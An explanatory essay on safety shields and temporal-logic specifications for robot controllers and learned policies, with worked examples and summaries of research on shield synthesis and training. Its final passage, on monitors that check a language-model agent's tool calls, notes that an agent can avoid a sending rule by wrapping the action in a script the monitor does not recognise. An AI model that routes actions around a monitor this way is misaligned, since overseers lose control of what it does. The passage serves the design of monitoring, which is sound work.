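Checking a system against an incomplete specification can still reveal serious faults. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for removing debris from orbit. Its engineers formalised 20 requirements after the system was built, including collision avoidance and grip force. Software that monitored these requirements detected faults the team had deliberately introduced. Tests on the physical robot also showed that hardware limits interfered with some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

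Leveson's claim fits ordinary software better than it fits current learned controllers. Programmers can usually make code meet a simple written requirement, but training often failed to make the Turtlebot's policies do so. An incomplete set of six requirements was enough to find violations in 778 of the 780 policies. Those would still be violations if the missing requirements were added, so it makes sense to start checking before the specification is complete. The omissions matter more for the two policies that passed, since they could still violate a missing requirement.

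## What can be done when the network cannot be proved to satisfy the formula?

Verification found faults in 778 of the Turtlebot's 780 policies but did not repair them, and for a much larger network a verifier may not produce a result. In either case, engineers can add a *shield*, which checks each action as the machine runs and replaces any that would break the specification, or they can use the formula in training to make violations rarer. A shield can guarantee safety without analysis of the network, but it needs a model of the surroundings and may keep the robot from ever reaching its destination.

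### Safety as a game

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) introduced shields in *Shield Synthesis* for hardware designs too complex to verify. One example is a traffic-light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may respond to sensors, buttons and even the weather, but the shield enforces only three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other.

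Keeping both lights red forever would satisfy all three rules. Bloem and colleagues therefore also required *minimum interference*, meaning the shield changes the controller's output only when necessary and as little as possible. After an error, their shield may depart from the controller's output for at most k steps in a row. If a second error occurs during those steps, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its output close to the controller's.

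An older approach, *reactive synthesis*, builds the whole controller from a formula. Unlike a shield, which needs only the critical rules, it needs a complete specification, and that can be as hard to write as the controller itself.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted shields to learned controllers in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They build a shield in four steps:

1. Translate the safety formula into an automaton, a finite machine that keeps track of whether a trace has broken the formula.
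2. Describe everything the surroundings might do, using finitely many states.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the controller and the surroundings take turns. The controller wins if the run never breaks the formula.
4. Compute the *winning region*, the states from which the controller can win whatever the surroundings do.

At run time, the shield blocks every action that could lead out of the winning region. This makes the region an inductive invariant, so the formula holds for as long as the machine runs.

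Suppose a delivery robot shares this small grid with a trolley:

| A | B | desk |
|---|---|---|
| D | C | wall |

At each turn the robot waits or moves to a neighbouring cell, but not diagonally. The person pushing the trolley then does the same. The formula is G ¬hit, so the robot and the trolley must never be in the same cell. There are 20 ways to place them in different cells at the start of the robot's turn. To find the winning region, we remove the states from which the trolley can force a collision:

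- **First round.** The robot is at the desk and the trolley is in B. The robot's only way out is through B, and if it waits, the trolley can hit it. We remove this state.
- **Second round.** The robot is at the desk and the trolley is in A or C. If the robot moves to B, the trolley can hit it there. If it waits, the trolley can move to B, which leads to the state we have just removed. We remove these two states as well.
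- **Third round.** In each of the other 17 states, the robot has an action that keeps it within the 17, so we stop.

The shield now follows from the region. Here is what it allows in five of the 17 states:

| Robot | Trolley | Allowed action |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | go to D |
| A | C | wait |
| A | D | go to B |
| B | D | wait |
| desk | D | go to B |

In the fourth row, the trolley is as far from the robot as the square of four cells allows. If the network chooses "go to the desk", the trolley can't hit the robot on its next move but can trap it at the desk. The shield therefore makes the robot wait.

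In a water-tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues, the formula involves time, so the shield must act before the level reaches a limit. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed again, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres. Closing the valve can drain 3 litres before it can be reopened, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. The game has 602 states, and the shield took less than a second to build.

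### What the first shields achieved

Alshiekh and colleagues built a shield for a 9-by-9 grid in 2 seconds and one for a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent in 0.6 seconds. Only the unshielded robots ever received negative rewards. In a driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded learners also learned faster in most of the tasks.

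The shield has to stay on after training. Even if training penalises the network for each blocked action, the final policy may choose some unsafe actions. Without a penalty, training does not discourage unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones.

A shield's size depends on the formula and the model of the surroundings, not on the network, so the same shield works for a network of any size. But someone has to write the model, and the guarantee lapses if something happens that the model excludes, such as a person pushing the trolley two cells in one turn. Models also grow quickly as they include more detail, and Marzari and colleagues note that most demonstrations of shielding in reinforcement learning have been small and discrete.

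### Shields for numbers

The shields above choose among a few separate actions, while many controllers output numbers such as speeds. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, build shields from formulas that contain numerical comparisons. In their example, the surroundings choose a whole number x at each step and the controller answers with a whole number y. The formula is

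G ((x < 10 ⇒ X (y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 ⇒ y ≤ x)).

Suppose the surroundings produce x values of 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the network outputs y values of 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The first four outputs are acceptable. At the fifth step, y must be above 9 because the previous x was 5, and at most 10 because the current x is 10. The shield replaces 11 with 10, the only acceptable value. If the first rule had required y > 11, no output would be acceptable when an x of 5 is followed by an x of 10, so no shield could exist.

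The method replaces each comparison, such as y > 9, with a true-or-false variable and adds a formula that records which combinations of values are possible. Existing tools can then solve the game. At run time, the shield converts the numbers into true-or-false values and checks them. If it has to correct the network's output, an arithmetic solver finds an acceptable y. The engineer can also have the solver find the acceptable y closest to the network's choice.

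On 13 specifications from a 2019 study, producing the final output took 0.157 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.557 for that study's method. Asking for the closest acceptable value raised the average to 0.171. A robot that makes ten decisions a second has 100 milliseconds for each, so a shield like this would hardly slow it down. (These times don't include building the shield.)

A solver is still awkward to run on a small onboard computer, because it might not finish in time and might return different answers to the same query. *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* (Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, 2024) replaces the solver with functions that a tool computes in advance. The paper uses these functions to build complete controllers, but a shield could presumably use them too.

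### Shields that accept a small risk

If every action carries some risk, no shield can rule out a violation. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies shields that keep the probability of a violation below a chosen bound. Limiting the risk of each action separately doesn't achieve this, because small risks add up over a long run. These shields therefore take the history of the run into account.

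In an ordinary safety game, one shield allows every safe action. With a bound on the probability of failure, there may be no such shield. Suppose the bound is 1% and a route has two shortcuts, each with a 1% risk. A shield can allow either shortcut but not both, so the designer has to choose which one to allow.

The probabilities are often unknown. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the system learn the model the shield depends on, so any guarantee also depends on how accurate that model is.

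### How a shield can destroy progress

In the grid with the trolley, the shield never lets the robot enter the desk's cell, because the robot can enter only from B, and wherever the trolley is at that moment, the trolley can hit or trap the robot. Under the model, the shield is right to block the move every time, but it also blocks the only way to the desk, so the robot never delivers anything.

One could add the assumption that nobody pushes the trolley into the desk's cell. That cell is then always safe, so the shield lets the robot enter it but doesn't make it go there. The shield would never correct a network that kept the robot out of the trolley's way but never took it to the desk.

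A shield can create a loop that the network doesn't have. Suppose the Turtlebot faces its target through a gap that the shield treats as too narrow. The network outputs "forward", and the shield replaces this with "left". The network then outputs "right", which turns the robot back towards the target, and the two steps repeat forever. The query for alternating loops would not find this loop, because the network never outputs "left" in the first position. Engineers therefore have to check progress for the network and the shield together.

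Better replacement actions make such loops less likely. In one version of the method by Alshiekh and colleagues, the network ranks several actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one, though loops can still occur. On the 15-by-9 grid, only the version with three ranked actions and no penalty for blocked ones found the best route.

A shield can enforce the deadline F≤50 desk in the same way as other safety properties. It blocks any action after which the robot could no longer be sure of reaching the desk by step 50. Such a shield exists only if the controller can win the game against its environment, meaning that it can meet the deadline whatever the environment does. If somebody may leave the trolley in B for as long as they like, the controller can't win, so no shield can be built.

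### Pushing the robot towards its goal

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, enforce progress without a deadline. Their shield works with policies that give each action a probability. An algorithm first solves the game for the whole formula, including its liveness part, and marks three kinds of restriction:

- actions the robot must never take
- actions it must eventually stop taking
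- groups of actions that it must not neglect for ever. If the robot keeps returning to states where a group is available, it must keep taking actions from that group.

At run time, the shield sets the probability of the forbidden actions to zero and lowers the probability of actions of the second kind each time the robot takes one. For each group, it counts the chances the robot has missed since it last took an action from the group. It multiplies this count by a chosen factor and adds the result to the probabilities of the group's actions. It then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1 and removes any action at or below a small threshold.

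For example, the corridor robot in front of the shut door chooses "forward" with probability 0.1 and "back" with probability 0.9. With a factor of 0.1, ten missed chances raise the weight of "forward" from 0.1 to 1.1, and its probability to 1.1/2 = 55%. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield removes "back" after 170 missed chances, and the robot has to move forward. The shield therefore ensures that the robot opens the door on every trace, rather than only with probability 1. A larger factor makes the robot open the door sooner but overrides the policy more.

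Anand and colleagues tested this on 383 random grids. The policies maximised a reward, while the formula required the robot to keep returning to a certain region. At similar rewards, robots with the shield visited the region much more often than robots whose actions were made more random instead. The team also used the shield to guide a simulated lunar lander to its landing pad. Under its original policy, the lander touched down safely, but not necessarily on the pad.

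The guarantee holds only if the robot starts in a state from which it can satisfy the formula and the designer knows which states each action can lead to. The second condition is hard to meet for continuous systems such as the lander. A model used for safety may include moves that the machine can't make, since these only add caution, but a model used for progress must leave them out because the shield might rely on one. Anand and colleagues leave models that meet both needs to future work.

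### Training towards the formula

Engineers who lack a usable model of the surroundings can still use the formula in training. One method is to run the formula's automaton alongside the robot and give a reward when the automaton reaches a state that marks success. For ¬hit U desk, the reward could be 1 for reaching the desk without a collision and 0 otherwise.

The best policy for this reward may still take a risky shortcut, as it may with a finite penalty for collisions. With a discount factor of 0.99, a safe route of 60 steps has an expected return of 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. A route of 20 steps that ends in a collision one time in five has a higher expected return of 0.8 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.65.

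Another method adds rules for particular scenarios. For example, G (left ⇒ X ¬right) forbids a right turn immediately after a left turn, which targets the alternating loop that nearly all the Turtlebot policies could fall into. Training then maximises the reward while keeping the average number of violations per run below a limit, usually by raising the penalty for violations whenever the average exceeds it. But a limit of 0.01 still lets one run in a hundred break the rule. The average also covers only situations that came up in training, and the rule still allows a robot to turn left for ever.

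The score from signal temporal logic, which measures how clearly a trace satisfies or violates a formula, can also serve as an objective. But if a planner looks ten steps ahead and the task takes thirty, ordinary logic counts every plan as a failure. *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (Matheu, Damera and colleagues, 2026) adds a third verdict, "unknown", for unfinished tasks. It also adds random noise to the basic statements, which gives each plan a probability of success that changes smoothly as the plan changes, so an algorithm can improve the plan in small steps. The paper uses this method to choose commands for a simulated robot arm, not to train a network. A high probability of success in this calculation guides the search but doesn't prove that the arm will complete its task.

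In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how training affected a much larger controller. They started with a *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and an English instruction into movements. Their version also receives a formula in signal temporal logic. If a drone is told to circle a table, the formula might require it to stay a certain distance from the table.

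In training, the model first learned to imitate flights that satisfied the formula it was given. It then learned from pairs of similar flights to prefer the one that clearly satisfied the formula over the one that clearly violated it. In simulated quadcopter flights, the share that satisfied the formula was 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points higher than for the original model, while success at the English task fell by at most 1.8 points. The tests included formulas not used in training.

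The improvement is large and the drawback is small, but the original model never received the formulas, so part of the gain may come just from telling the model what to do. The results are also averages over test flights, so they don't show that any particular formula will hold on the next flight.

### Temporal rules for models too large to verify

Wang and colleagues use the formula to shape the model's behaviour rather than to block its actions at run time. Other teams filter the output of a vision-language-action model. Some of these filters use barrier functions, and others predict where the robot will go and adjust its actions accordingly. Another option is to sample several actions and favour those whose predicted paths score well on a temporal formula.

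These filters don't have to analyse the model, but many need positions and distances, which the model doesn't supply. Errors in estimating them from camera images can undermine the filter. Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to guarantee a safe action will always remain available when a filter enforces a temporal formula. The winning region provides that guarantee in a finite game.

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or a file system, are easier to monitor in this respect. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that checks temporal rules on the sequence of an agent's tool calls. A rule may allow an action only after a certain check, require the agent to meet an obligation before it releases a piece of work, or forbid data to flow from one place to another. "Send nothing before approval", for example, is a weak until:

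(¬send U approved) ∨ G ¬send.

The sequence of calls so far is finite, so the monitor can turn such a rule into a formula without temporal operators and pass it to a solver. If the agent's fourth call is "send", the solver only has to check whether approval came at the first, second or third call.

The monitor needs no model of the surroundings, because refusing a tool call can't break a rule of this kind. A car at 20 m/s can't stay safe simply by refusing an action, so its shield has to plan ahead. However, the monitor can't enforce progress by refusing calls. It can block the release of a program until the agent has run the tests, but it can't make the agent release the program, and an agent that keeps requesting a forbidden call may make no more progress than the robot waiting in B. The rules also depend on what the monitor recognises. If an agent writes a script that sends an email, and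 the monitor records only "run script", the rule about sending never applies.
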